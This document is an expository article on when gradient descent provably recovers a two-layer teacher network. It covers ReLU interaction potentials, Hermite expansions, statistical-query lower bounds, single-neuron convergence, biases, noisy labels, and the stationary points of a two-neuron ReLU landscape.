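# When gradient descent provably learns a two-layer neural network, and which target functions it cannot recover

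## Teacher, student, loss and the forms of gradient descent

A neural network is a function built from many copies of one simple unit, with adjustable numbers called weights. A two-layer network has one layer of these units, called hidden nodes or neurons. Each hidden node applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to a weighted sum of the inputs. The network's output is a weighted sum of the hidden nodes' outputs. Practitioners fit the weights by gradient descent, starting from random values and repeatedly shifting every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error on examples.

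Gradient descent is not guaranteed, in general, to train a neural network successfully. The error is a non-convex function of the weights, so it can have many local minima, and fitting even very small networks to arbitrary data is NP-hard. Theorists therefore study a controlled setting in which a fixed two-layer network, the teacher, labels random inputs. They train a second network, the student, on these labelled inputs and ask whether gradient descent makes it converge to the teacher. If the student has at least as many nodes as the teacher, it can represent the teacher exactly, so a failure cannot come from a lack of capacity.

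The set-up comes from statistical physics. In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla analysed "soft committee machines", two-layer networks whose hidden nodes all have output weight one. They let the number of inputs go to infinity, which reduces training to a few differential equations for the overlaps between weight vectors. Two companion papers appeared in physics journals in 1995, according to Solla's *Recent preprints*.

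Theorems about networks of finite size came some two decades later. In 2014 Andoni and colleagues proved that gradient descent on a network with very many hidden nodes can learn polynomials, and Livni and colleagues reported experiments in which a student the same size as its teacher got stuck, while a larger one did better. Brutzkus and Globerson (2017), in *Globally Optimal Gradient Descent for a ConvNet with Gaussian Inputs*, proved that gradient descent finds the best weights of a small convolutional network when the inputs are Gaussian, and that fitting the same network is NP-complete when the inputs may follow any distribution. Tian (2017), in *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network*, derived a closed-form expression for the average gradient. Ge, Lee and Ma (2017), in *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks with Landscape Design*, redesigned the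 loss so that it has no bad local minima. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that the ordinary loss does have them.

### The model

Write x for an input, a list of d numbers, and w·x for the weighted sum of its entries with weights w. The teacher has k hidden nodes and the student has n:

teacher: f(x) = b₁σ(v₁·x) + … + bₖσ(vₖ·x)

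student: g(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + aₙσ(wₙ·x)

Here σ is the activation function, which in most of the cases that follow is the ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z). The vectors vⱼ and the output weights bⱼ never change. Training adjusts the wᵢ and sometimes the aᵢ, though many theorems fix all output weights at one. A student with n larger than k is over-parameterised.

The inputs are standard Gaussian, meaning that each entry of x is drawn independently from the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Nearly all the mathematics below relies on this strong assumption. A standard Gaussian is the same in every direction, so averages over x depend only on the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them. The sums w·x and v·x are jointly Gaussian with covariance w·v. Ge and colleagues note that a linear change of variables reduces other Gaussian inputs to this case.

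The loss is half the squared difference between the two networks, averaged over all inputs:

L = ½ E[(g(x) − f(x))²]

where E stands for the average over x. This is the population loss, the error that infinitely many examples would give. An actual data set gives the empirical loss, an average over finitely many examples, which only approximates it.

### Forms of gradient descent

The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Gradient descent on the population loss repeatedly replaces the weights w by w − η∇L, where η is a small step size called the learning rate. As the step size shrinks towards zero, the steps approach a smooth path called gradient flow, which solves the differential equation dw/dt = −∇L. Along this path the loss changes at the rate −|∇L|², so it can never rise, as Tian points out. That alone makes gradient flow much easier to analyse than real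 training.

In practice, gradients must be estimated from examples. Full-batch gradient descent uses the same m examples at every step. Mini-batch stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws b fresh examples at each step. Online SGD draws one fresh example at each step and then discards it, so a bound on the number of steps is also a bound on the number of examples. In *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) count Tb examples for T steps of mini-batch SGD, and m examples for full-batch descent regardless of the number of steps.

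A theorem about the population loss describes the gradient averaged over the data distribution. A separate question is how many examples are needed for the gradient computed from a sample to be close to that average, and several early papers postpone it. Brutzkus and Globerson, for example, explicitly leave the finite-sample case to later work.

### The loss as a sum over pairs

The loss looks complicated, but it splits into terms that involve only two hidden nodes at a time. Define the interaction potential of two weight vectors as the average product of the corresponding hidden nodes:

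Φ(w, v) = E[σ(w·x) σ(v·x)]

Now multiply out the square in L. Every product pairs one hidden node with another, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. So

L = ½ Σ aᵢaₗ Φ(wᵢ, wₗ) − Σ aᵢbⱼ Φ(wᵢ, vⱼ) + ½ Σ bⱼbₘ Φ(vⱼ, vₘ)

where each sum runs over all pairs. The last sum pairs teacher nodes with each other and is a constant. The middle sum pairs students with teachers, and its minus sign means that the loss falls as a student node comes to resemble a teacher node (if their output weights have the same sign). The opening sum pairs students with students and penalises them for resembling one another. Training is a contest between these two tendencies: every student node drifts towards the teacher nodes and away from the other students. Panigrahy, Sachdeva and Zhang (2018), in *Convergence Results for Neural Networks via Electrodynamics*, read the formula as a law of force between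 electric charges, an idea that a later section takes up.

The activation function and the input distribution enter the loss only through Φ. Two activations with the same potential would give the same landscape.

### The potential of two ReLU nodes

For the ReLU and Gaussian inputs there is a closed form. Let θ be the angle between w and v, and |w| the length of w. Then

Φ(w, v) = (1/2π) |w| |v| (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)

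Brutzkus and Globerson credit the formula to Cho and Saul, who published it in 2009. The product of the two nodes depends only on the projection of x onto the plane of w and v. This projection is a two-dimensional Gaussian with a random length r and a uniformly random direction φ, measured from w. The product is |w||v| r² cos φ cos(φ − θ) on the wedge of directions, of width π − θ, where both cosines are positive, and zero elsewhere. The average of r² is 2, and integrating the product of the cosines over the wedge gives the formula.

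For unit vectors, the potential is 1/2 when they coincide, about 0.30 at 60 degrees, 1/(2π) ≈ 0.16 at a right angle, and 0 when they point in opposite directions, because then no input activates both nodes. Two perpendicular ReLU nodes still interact, because their outputs are never negative and so the average product is positive.

Gradient descent needs the slope of this function. Differentiating with respect to w gives

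∇Φ(w, v) = (1/2π) ( |v| sin θ · w/|w| + (π − θ) v )

One part points along v, with a strength proportional to the wedge on which both nodes are active. The other points along w itself and only changes its length. For a student with one ReLU node and a teacher with one, both with output weight one, the pieces combine to

∇L = ½(w − v) + (1/2π) ( θv − (|v|/|w|) sin θ · w )

which is Tian's formula, up to a factor for the number of samples. The term ½(w − v) is a straight pull towards the teacher, the same as for a purely linear node except for the factor one half, which is there because a ReLU ignores half of the inputs. The bracket is the correction for nonlinearity and vanishes when the two vectors point the same way. Averaging over Gaussian inputs has smoothed out the kink in the ReLU everywhere except at w = 0, where the limit of the gradient depends on the direction of approach. Gradient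 descent usually starts from small weights, close to that one bad point.

### The Hermite expansion

Other activations rarely have such a neat formula, and there is a more general tool. The Hermite polynomials h₀, h₁, h₂, … are the polynomials that behave like perpendicular unit vectors under the Gaussian average: E[hⱼ(z)hₖ(z)] is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. The first few are

h₀ = 1, h₁ = z, h₂ = (z² − 1)/√2, h₃ = (z³ − 3z)/√6

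Any reasonable function σ is a sum of them, σ = c₀h₀ + c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + …, with coefficients cₖ = E[σ(z)hₖ(z)].

The ReLU has c₀ = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40, c₁ = 1/2, c₂ = 1/(2√π) ≈ 0.28, c₃ = 0 and c₄ ≈ −0.08. All further odd coefficients are zero, and the even ones alternate in sign and shrink in magnitude. *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) uses the cubic z³ − 3z as an example. This equals √6·h₃, so its only non-zero coefficient is at degree three. The plain cubic z³ = √6·h₃ + 3h₁ also has a linear part.

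The expansion is useful because of one identity. If s and t are standard Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, then E[hⱼ(s)hₖ(t)] equals ρᵏ when j = k and zero otherwise. Take unit vectors w and v, so that w·x and v·x have correlation ρ = w·v. Expanding both nodes and averaging, all the cross terms drop out:

Φ(w, v) = c₀² + c₁²ρ + c₂²ρ² + c₃²ρ³ + …

For unit vectors, the potential is a power series in their inner product ρ, with no negative coefficients. For the ReLU, the series begins 1/(2π) + ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π), which matches the closed form. For the cubic, it is 6ρ³.

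The difference appears at the start of training, when the student and teacher directions are almost perpendicular. Two random directions in d dimensions have an inner product ρ of around 1/√d, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. At ρ = 0.01, the slope of the potential is about 0.25 for ReLU and 18ρ², or 0.0018, for the cubic, so a student node with the cubic activation gets very little gradient toward the teacher. The lowest non-zero degree therefore determines how long the initial search takes. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) named this degree the information exponent in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*.

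Ge and colleagues put the series back into the loss. Provided all weight vectors have length one, the loss becomes

L = ½ Σₖ cₖ² ‖ Σ aᵢ wᵢ^⊗k − Σ bⱼ vⱼ^⊗k ‖²

where w^⊗k is the table of all products of k entries of w, and ‖·‖² adds up the squares of a table's entries. At degree one the student has to match the weighted sum of the teacher's vectors, at degree two a matrix built from them, at degree three a cube of numbers, and so on, all with one set of weights. These demands can conflict. Two student nodes that both point halfway between two teacher nodes can match degree one exactly and still get degree two wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) traces the bad valleys of the squared loss to this, a student that matches the low-order tables without having found the right vectors.

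### Minima and saddles

The loss is like the height of a landscape whose map coordinates are the weights. Gradient descent moves downhill and stops where the ground is level. A level point can be a global minimum, which is the bottom of the deepest valley. It can also be a spurious local minimum, the bottom of a higher valley, where no small step leads down although lower ground exists elsewhere. Plain gradient descent does not get out of a spurious local minimum. Finally, a level point can be a saddle, like the top of a mountain pass, where the ground rises on two sides and falls on the other two. The function x² − y² has a saddle at the origin.

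The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, helps classify points where the gradient is zero. If all its eigenvalues are positive, the point is a local minimum. If at least one is negative, the point is a saddle or a local maximum, and the loss decreases along the corresponding eigenvector.

Some of this structure is unavoidable in teacher–student landscapes because renumbering the student's hidden nodes leaves its output unchanged. A teacher with k distinct nodes therefore has at least k! equally good solutions, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for k = 20. The same symmetry gives two student nodes with identical weights identical gradients, so gradient flow never separates them, even if a slight difference between them would grow.

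### Low error, the right subspace, the right nodes

"The student learned the teacher" can mean three things. Low prediction error means L is small. Subspace recovery means the student has identified the space spanned by v₁, …, vₖ, the few directions of the input on which the labels depend. Node recovery, or simply recovery, means the student's vectors converge to the teacher's, up to reordering.

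In Saad and Solla's example with three student nodes and three perpendicular teacher nodes, most of the error disappears before any student node finds a teacher node. For small learning rates, the error drops early in training and then levels off at 0.0203. By their formula, a student that always outputs zero has an error of 0.5, so this plateau is about 96% lower. At that point all three student nodes share the same weight vector, which is equally close to each teacher node and spans only one dimension of the teacher's three-dimensional subspace. The student nodes specialise later, after a wait that grows as the learning rate shrinks. In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this sequence for two ReLU nodes, which first gather near the line midway between the teachers.

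A student cannot always recover the teacher's nodes, because different nodes can compute the same function. If σ(z) = z² and the teacher has two nodes with perpendicular unit weight vectors and output weights of one, it computes the squared length of the input's projection onto the plane those vectors span. Any other perpendicular pair of unit vectors in that plane gives the same function. Even if a student has zero error and the right plane, no amount of data would reveal which pair the teacher used.

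Bruna and Hsu put the number of examples needed in principle to recover an r-dimensional subspace to accuracy ε at only about dr/ε². But the method that achieves this compares too many candidate subspaces for any computer to handle when d is large. The theorems measure how many more examples gradient descent needs.

### A learner that sees only averages

To prove that gradient descent fails, we need to specify what it can observe about the data. Kearns's statistical query (SQ) model does this. An SQ learner submits a function q(x, y) of the input and label and receives the average of q over the data, without seeing individual examples. An adversary may choose the error in this average, up to a tolerance τ. A correlational query is the special case q(x, y) = y·p(x), where p is a function of the input alone.

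*Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (Goel, Gollakota and colleagues, 2020) shows that gradient descent on the squared loss fits this description. The gradient of E[(g(x) − y)²] is 2E[g∇g] − 2E[y∇g]. The first average does not involve the labels, so anyone who knows the input distribution can compute it. The labels affect training only through the second average, which is a list of correlational queries, one per weight. If no learner restricted to such queries can find the teacher efficiently, then neither can gradient descent, whatever the student's size or architecture.

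The tolerance τ represents the noise from using finite data. A gradient averaged over b examples is off by about 1/√b, so *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) sets τ to that value. Halving the tolerance then requires four times as many examples. This is a heuristic rather than a theorem, because sampling noise is random while the model allows the worst possible error within the tolerance.

SGD on single examples is not limited to statistical queries. Abbe and colleagues show that what SGD can learn depends on the batch size b and the rounding error ρ of the gradient. When b is much larger than log(d)/ρ², SGD can do no more than a statistical query learner. When bρ is below 1/8, SGD on a suitably constructed network can imitate any learning algorithm that works from samples. The networks in that proof are artificial, but the result is an obstacle to a general impossibility theorem. Goel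 and colleagues observe that an unconditional lower bound for SGD would prove P ≠ NP.

Reusing data is a more ordinary way for gradient descent to go beyond correlational queries. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) illustrates this with one node that starts at zero and takes two steps on the same example (x, y). After the first step, the weights are proportional to y·x. The second gradient contains y times σ′ evaluated at those weights, so y now appears inside a nonlinear function, and the average of such a term is no longer a correlational query. Lower bounds for correlational learners therefore apply to online SGD, at least heuristically, but not to full-batch descent that uses the same examples twice.

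## A single ReLU neuron, and a linear function

The smallest possible teacher has one hidden ReLU node with output weight one, f(x) = σ(v·x). Give the student one node as well, with weights w at an angle θ to v. Sorted by direction, Tian's gradient for Gaussian inputs is

∇L = ½w − (1/2π) ( |v| sin θ · w/|w| + (π − θ) v )

Only the gradient's term along v changes the direction of the student's weight vector w. For step sizes up to 2, each step of gradient descent produces a positive multiple of w plus a positive multiple of v, so the new vector lies between w and the teacher v, and its angle to v shrinks.

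Under gradient flow the angle and the length obey

dθ/dt = −(π − θ) sin θ · |v| / (2π|w|)

d|w|/dt = −½|w| + (|v|/2π) (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)

The angle stops changing only at θ = 0 or θ = π, and a random start points exactly away from the teacher (θ = π) with probability zero. The length of w cannot shrink to zero, because the bracket in its equation is positive for every θ below π, which makes a very short w grow. As θ goes to 0, the bracket goes to π and the length converges to |v|.

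### One step by hand

Take two unit vectors at a right angle, which is close to the angle a random start gives in high dimension. With θ = π/2 the gradient is (½ − 1/2π)w − ¼v, or 0.341w − 0.25v. A step of size 1 gives

new w = 0.659w + 0.25v

The tangent of the new angle is 0.659/0.25, so the angle falls from 90 to about 69 degrees, and the loss falls from 0.341 to 0.192. The next three steps bring the angle to 44, 24 and 12 degrees. After that, each step roughly halves the angle because it halves the part of w perpendicular to v. The length of w drops to about 0.67 over the first two steps before it recovers, because a shorter w gives a lower loss when it points in the wrong direction.

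### From half of the starts to nearly all of them

The earliest proof for this case covered only half of the random starts. Tian showed that gradient flow shrinks the distance |w − v| everywhere inside the ball |w − v| < |v|. The origin lies on the surface of this ball. Near the origin the ball looks like a half-space, so a tiny random start lands inside it with probability just under one half. If the sampling radius exceeds |v| by a constant factor, this probability is exponentially small in d.

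The missing half is an artefact of the proof. *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) tracks the angle instead, and proves that gradient flow from a standard random start converges with probability 1 − e^(−Ω(d)), with the distance to the teacher decaying exponentially in time. The theorem holds for any sufficiently spread-out input distribution that looks the same in every direction, including the Gaussian.

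Both of these results are about the population loss. For a finite sample, *Learning ReLUs via Gradient Descent* (Soltanolkotabi, 2017) analyses gradient descent that starts from w = 0 and uses the same n Gaussian examples at every step. After t steps, the distance to the teacher v is at most |v|/2^t. This requires on the order of d examples, which is the best possible up to a constant because v has d unknown entries. If the weights are known to have some structure, such as sparsity, the algorithm can use fewer than d examples by projecting onto the set of vectors with that structure after each step.

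Starting at exactly zero matters a good deal here. The ReLU has no derivative at zero, and under the convention that assigns it a positive one, the first gradient is proportional to −E[σ(v·x)x]. For Gaussian inputs this points exactly along −v, so the first step of gradient descent moves along v. Yehudai and Shamir object that this holds only at that single point, and that the gradient at nearby points can have a different direction.

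Their own guarantee for online SGD doesn't need the special initialization, but it requires far more examples. For inputs with squared length around d, their bound on the step size implies that this number grows at least as fast as d⁵. They leave open how much the polynomial bound can be improved, and nothing suggests that SGD needs that many examples.

Li and colleagues describe the one-neuron case as relatively well understood. This applies when the student network is the same size as the teacher. A student with extra neurons converges more slowly, as a later section explains.

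### Which activations and which inputs

Gaussian inputs are more than the argument needs. Yehudai and Shamir prove convergence under two conditions:

- **Inputs.** Project x onto the plane spanned by w and v. The density of the projection must be at least some β > 0 everywhere within a distance α of the origin.
- **Activation.** σ never decreases, and its slope is at least some γ > 0 between 0 and 2α.

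A Gaussian satisfies the condition on inputs, with α and β independent of d. The ReLU, the leaky ReLU and the usual sigmoids satisfy the condition on the activation.

The proof looks at whether a small gradient step reduces the distance to v, which happens when this quantity is positive:

(w − v)·∇L = E[ (σ(w·x) − σ(v·x)) · σ′(w·x) · (w·x − v·x) ]

Because σ never decreases, the two differences always have the same sign, so no input contributes a negative amount. It is enough to find some inputs that contribute a positive amount. Inputs near the origin that activate both nodes do, because the problem behaves like ordinary linear regression there. The density condition guarantees enough of these inputs unless w and v point in nearly opposite directions. For |w| ≤ 2 and an angle of at most π − δ between w and v, the quantity is at least α⁴βγ² sin³(δ/4)/(8√2) times |w − v|².

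If the input distribution is not rotationally symmetric, convergence is guaranteed from only about half of the small random starts, because the angle between student and teacher may grow at first. Yehudai and Shamir ran gradient descent in two dimensions on Gaussian inputs with mean (0, 1) and a teacher (1, 0). The student reached the teacher from three different starts, but the angle between them increased at first.

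If the slope of σ is at least γ everywhere, as for the leaky ReLU, gradient descent converges from every starting point, provided the inputs have bounded moments and vary in all directions.

Without the condition on inputs, gradient descent can fail. Yehudai and Shamir build a distribution with only d possible inputs, one along each coordinate axis. They choose the sign of each input so that it fails to activate a randomly initialised student with probability at least one half. Only the i-th input affects the i-th weight, so if that input does not activate the student, the weight never changes. With probability exponentially close to one, at least a quarter of the weights are stuck, and the loss never falls below 1/(8d), compared with 1/(2d) for a student that always outputs zero.

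Gradient descent can fail because of the activation, for example when it is periodic and the inputs are Gaussian. If the teacher's weight vector v is a random unit vector, the gradient at any fixed w barely depends on v, with a variance over v of order e^(−d). Exponentially small noise is then enough to keep gradient descent from finding v for exponentially many steps. Monotonicity is sufficient to rule this out but not necessary, since gradient methods also learn σ(z) = z². The time needed to learn other non-monotone activations depends on the information exponent, which a later section covers.

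### Adding a bias

Practical networks nearly always add a constant to the weighted sum, so a node computes σ(w·x + b). This is the same as giving every input an extra coordinate fixed at 1, with b as its weight. The extra coordinate has no spread, so the condition on inputs fails.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *Learning a Single Neuron with Bias Using Gradient Descent*, show that adding a bias also changes the loss landscape. Without a bias, the only stationary points are the teacher and the origin. With a bias and inputs confined to a ball of radius c, every student with −b/|w| ≥ c is also stationary, because no input activates it. These dead students form a cone on which the loss equals that of a student that always outputs zero. For Gaussian inputs, the gradient there is exponentially small rather than zero, which makes little difference on a computer.

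Gradient descent can end up in the cone from two natural initializations. Suppose the inputs are uniform on a small ball and the bias, like the other weights, is initialized uniformly on [−1, 1]. Roughly half the time, the bias is negative and outweighs anything the inputs can contribute, so gradient descent never changes the weights.

Starting the bias at zero, as common software does, removes that problem, but the student can still die. Vardi and colleagues take a teacher with a bias so negative that it is active only on a thin sliver at the edge of the ball. With probability close to one half, no input activates both the student and the teacher. The student's gradient then does not depend on the teacher's direction, and the student dies. In high dimension, a dead student has almost no loss under uniform inputs, because the sliver has exponentially small probability. If half of the inputs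 fall in the sliver, the loss is no longer negligible.

All the bad stationary points have the same loss as the zero student. So if the student starts with a loss below that value, and the steps are small enough that the loss never rises, it cannot end at any of them. Vardi and colleagues prove that it then converges to the teacher at a linear rate, meaning that each step shrinks the error by a constant factor. Setting the bias to zero and drawing w from a small sphere gives a low enough starting loss with probability 1 − e^(−Ω(d)), as long as the teacher's bias is not too negative. This is because, for small w, correlation with the teacher lowers the loss in proportion to |w|, while the student's own output raises it only in proportion to |w|².

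For a neuron without a bias, the same argument raises the success probability from about one half to nearly one when the input distribution is not rotationally symmetric.

### Noisy labels

When the labels are arbitrary, the natural target is OPT, the error of the best single neuron. Frei, Cao and Gu (2020), in *Agnostic Learning of a Single Neuron with Gradient Descent*, proved that gradient descent on a finite sample reaches error O(OPT) + ε when the activation is strictly increasing, but only O(√OPT) + ε for the ReLU. The difference is large when OPT is small. For example, if OPT is 0.0001, √OPT is 0.01. When the labels come from a true neuron plus zero-mean noise, the paper's error bounds hardly depend on the dimension.

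Later work has closed the gap for Gaussian inputs, though often with algorithms other than plain gradient descent. *Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals* (2024) uses projected gradient descent to reach O(OPT) error in polynomial time for a ReLU with any bias. *Robustly Learning Monotone Single-Index Models* (Wang, Zarifis and colleagues, 2025) gives a constant-factor guarantee when the activation is unknown, provided it is monotone and has a bounded moment of order slightly above two. Its updates follow a constructed vector field instead of the gradient.

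*Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) studies data from K groups with different distributions. About d/ε² examples per group, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to recover the weight vector with squared error at most a constant times the best achievable error, plus ε.

A negative bias also raises the number of labels required, even without noise. If the neuron is active on at least half of the inputs, about d labels suffice, up to powers of log(1/ε). For an arbitrary bias, according to *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (2026), a learner that receives random examples needs d times a polynomial in 1/ε, because most labels are zero and reveal little. If the learner can choose which inputs are labelled, the number of labels needed without noise drops to order 1/p + d, where p is the probability that the neuron is active. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm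 for the noisy case that uses a near-optimal number of labels.

### A linear function needs two nodes

A linear target f(x) = u·x looks easier than a ReLU, but a single ReLU node cannot represent it, because its output is never negative. With output weight one, the loss of a one-node student is ¼|w|² − ½w·u + ½|u|². This is a simple bowl with its bottom at w = u, where the loss is ¼|u|², half that of the zero student. Two nodes can do the job exactly, since

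u·x = σ(u·x) − σ(−u·x)

but their output weights must have opposite signs. Write the student as a₁σ(w₁·x) − a₂σ(w₂·x) with a₁ and a₂ positive. The solutions are a₁w₁ = u and a₂w₂ = −u.

Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026), in *When Both Layers Learn*, found that this small problem has infinitely many other stationary points, at a₁w₁ = (c + 1)u and a₂w₂ = cu for every c > 0 and every c < −1. For every c > 0, both nodes point along u and their difference is σ(u·x). The student fits the target perfectly on the half of the inputs that activates the nodes. On the other half it is wrong, but both nodes are inactive and get no gradient. The loss is again ¼|u|².

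These points are non-strict saddles. The Hessian has no negative eigenvalue there, only zero ones, so the standard theorems on escaping saddles, which require a direction of negative curvature, do not apply. A proof therefore has to show that gradient descent never reaches these points.

Tinaz and colleagues prove this for gradient descent on both layers at once, with Gaussian inputs and the same n examples at every step. The hidden weights start as small Gaussian vectors of length about s, the output weights start at about the same size, and their signs are correct from the outset. Training then goes through three phases:

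1. **Alignment.** While the weights are small, each step adds roughly a multiple of u to w₁ and of −u to w₂. Both come within 9 degrees of their targets. For a given step size, the number of steps depends on neither d nor s.
2. **Growth.** The weights of both layers grow together, over a number of steps proportional to log(√|u|/s).
3. **Refinement.** The products a₁w₁ and a₂w₂ converge to u and −u at a linear rate.

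The growth phase matters because of an inequality that holds whenever w₁ and w₂ are more than 90 degrees apart:

|∇L|² ≥ 0.05 · min(a₁², a₂²) · L

In this region the gradient is zero only where the loss is zero, so none of the saddles lies here. But while the output weights are tiny, the inequality guarantees very little progress. The weights of the two layers stay balanced in size because gradient flow conserves |wᵢ|² − aᵢ² for each node, and Tinaz and colleagues bound how far this quantity drifts when the steps are finite.

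The theorem needs n ≥ Cd examples for some constant C, which is the optimal order, and its conclusion fails with probability exponentially small in d. The assumption about signs is essential. In experiments with d = 100 and two nodes, training got stuck whenever both output weights started with the same sign, which happens half the time under ordinary random initialisation.

Extra nodes make this less likely. With four, all the signs agree in only one start out of eight. Wider students usually reached zero loss in the experiments. In the four-node runs, the sum over the nodes with positive output weights lined up with u or −u, as did the sum over those with negative ones, but no single node did. Tinaz and colleagues leave the proof for more than two nodes to future work.

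## Two ReLU neurons

A student with one node only has to turn towards its teacher. When the teacher has two nodes, the student's nodes must also end up at different ones, although at a small random start both receive nearly the same gradient. In October 2026 Li and colleagues worked out this case for the teacher

f(x) = σ(v₁·x) + σ(v₂·x)

whose weight vectors have length one and form an angle α of at most 90 degrees. The student has the same form, with weights w₁ and w₂, and its output weights stay fixed at one. It follows gradient flow on the population loss with standard Gaussian inputs.

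The bisector m is the unit vector along v₁ + v₂, and the splitting direction s is the unit vector along v₁ − v₂, so v₁ = cos(α/2) m + sin(α/2) s and v₂ = cos(α/2) m − sin(α/2) s. Changing the sign of s·x swaps the outputs of the two teacher nodes and leaves f(x) unchanged, so the Hermite expansion of f has no terms of odd degree in s·x. The bisector appears at degree one, with coefficient cos(α/2), while the splitting direction first appears at degree two, with coefficient sin²(α/2)/√π. When v₁ and v₂ are at a right angle, these coefficients are 0.71 and 0.28.

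At a random start in d dimensions, each student direction has an inner product of about 1/√d with m and with s. The pull towards m does not depend on this inner product, while the pull towards s is proportional to it and so is weaker by a factor of order √d. (In the terms of a later section, f has leap exponent two.) This relies on the teacher's equal output weights. If they were c₁ and c₂, the splitting direction would also appear at degree one, with coefficient ½(c₁ − c₂) sin(α/2), giving the student a pull towards s from the start that does not depend on the inner product.

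### The stationary points

Li and colleagues found every point with zero gradient at which both student weights are non-zero. Two lengths describe most of them:

R₊ = (2/π) ((π − α/2) cos(α/2) + sin(α/2))

R₋ = (2/π) (sin(α/2) − (α/2) cos(α/2))

When the teacher nodes are perpendicular, R₊ ≈ 1.51 and R₋ ≈ 0.097. At each stationary point, rescaling the student does not change the loss to first order, so E[g²] = E[gf] and L = ½E[f²] − ½E[g²]. For perpendicular teacher nodes, ½E[f²] is 0.659, which is the loss of a student that always outputs zero.

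| Stationary point | Student weights when α = 90° | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Global minimum | v₁ and v₂, in either order | 0 |
| Both nodes tilted out of the teacher's plane | length 0.85 each, 29° to either side of the plane | 0.074 |
| One node along the bisector, one opposite to it | 1.51m and −0.097m | 0.086 |
| Both nodes along the bisector | lengths adding up to 1.51 | 0.089 |
| Both nodes opposite to the bisector | lengths adding up to 0.097 | 0.657 |

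Every critical point except the global minimum is a saddle where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. These saddles are easier to handle than the flat ones that a linear target produces. When both neurons point the same way, they act as a single ReLU neuron and only their total length matters, so those saddles form line segments. The tilted saddles exist only when the input has at least three dimensions, and there is one for every direction perpendicular to the teacher's plane.

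So the loss has no spurious local minima away from zero weights. This depends on the small number of nodes, because Safran and Shamir found spurious minima in networks with six or more nodes.

### How the proof works

The gradient formula for two ReLU nodes turns "zero gradient" into an equation between vectors. Write T(w) for the teacher's pull on a student node w, which is (π − θ₁)v₁ + (π − θ₂)v₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the node's angles to the two teacher nodes. Write γ for the angle between the student nodes. Then the gradient for w₁ is zero exactly when

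T(w₁) + (some multiple of w₁) − (π − γ) w₂ = 0

and the same holds with the students exchanged. The proof solves this pair of equations in three steps.

**Reduction to three dimensions.** T(w₁) lies in the teacher's plane, so it has no component perpendicular to that plane. Among the perpendicular components, the remaining terms force those of w₁ and w₂ to be parallel. All four vectors therefore lie in a three-dimensional subspace, regardless of d.

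**Symmetry.** If at least one student node lies outside the plane, then neither node has any component along s. The proof uses the fact that when a node leans to one side of the bisector, the teacher's pull on it leans to the same side but less far. The equations also force the pulls T(w₁) and T(w₂) to point in the same direction, and they give the direction of w₂ as a positive multiple of T(w₁) minus a positive multiple of w₁. Suppose w₁ leans to one side. It leans further than T(w₁), so subtracting it leaves a vector that leans less far to that side than T(w₁). But w₂ must lean further than T(w₂), and therefore further than T(w₁). This is a contradiction, so neither node can lean to either side.

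**Planar cases.** Two planar problems remain. In the plane spanned by m and a perpendicular direction, Li and colleagues show that the two nodes must be mirror images of each other. Their common tilt then solves an equation in one unknown with exactly one root, which gives the tilted saddles.

In the teacher's plane, each student node has a length and an angle from the bisector, so a critical point must satisfy four scalar equations. The teacher turns each node towards the bisector, and each student node turns the other away from itself. These two effects can balance only if the nodes lie on opposite sides of the bisector, less than 180 degrees apart, or if both lie on its line. The remaining saddles lie on that line.

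For nodes on opposite sides, the proof goes through four arrangements relative to the teacher's vectors. When both student nodes lie between the teacher's, the equations first force them to make equal angles with the bisector, and then require

(π − γ/2) cot(γ/2) = (π − α/2) cot(α/2)

The left-hand side decreases steadily in γ, so γ = α and the student equals the teacher. The other three arrangements contain no solution.

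The comparison in the symmetry step and the classification both hold for angles α up to about 127.5 degrees, the solution of tan(α/2) = π − α/2. Beyond this angle, new stationary points appear where both student nodes point in the same direction, off the bisector.

### Tian's conjecture

Tian had already found the saddles along the bisector in 2017 and had a partial argument that no worse stationary points exist. The argument uses a function of the angles between student and teacher vectors. If this function has the same sign for both teacher nodes, the student cannot be at a stationary point. Tian conjectured that the function is positive when the teacher vector lies between the two student vectors and negative otherwise, and found no counterexample on a 10,000 by 10,000 grid. If the conjecture is true, two non-parallel student nodes in the teacher's plane cannot be stationary when both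 lie between the teacher's vectors or both lie outside. The case with one node between them and one outside remained open, as did the case of students outside the plane.

Wu, Luo and Lee proved in *No Spurious Local Minima in a Two Hidden Unit ReLU Network* (2018) that every local minimum is global. According to Li and colleagues, the proof assumes that the teacher nodes are perpendicular and the student weights are held at length one. Fixing the lengths leaves only the directions of the weights to learn, because the student's nodes cannot grow, shrink or divide a total length between them.

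Li and colleagues interpret Tian's conjecture as the broader statement that the unrestricted loss for two nodes has no spurious local minima. Their theorem proves this statement for angles up to 90 degrees, without the inequality that Tian checked numerically.

### Collapse onto the bisector

A landscape without bad minima still leaves open which way gradient flow goes. From a small start, it goes to a saddle first. The direction of a student node changes at the rate

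(1/(2π|w₁|)) × the part of T(w₁) − (π − γ)w₂ perpendicular to w₁

While the weights are tiny, the term with w₂ is negligible and the factor 1/|w₁| is large. The teacher's pull turns each node towards the bisector, except at m and −m, where the pull has no component perpendicular to the node. The turning takes time proportional to the node's starting length, so the nodes line up before they have grown much.

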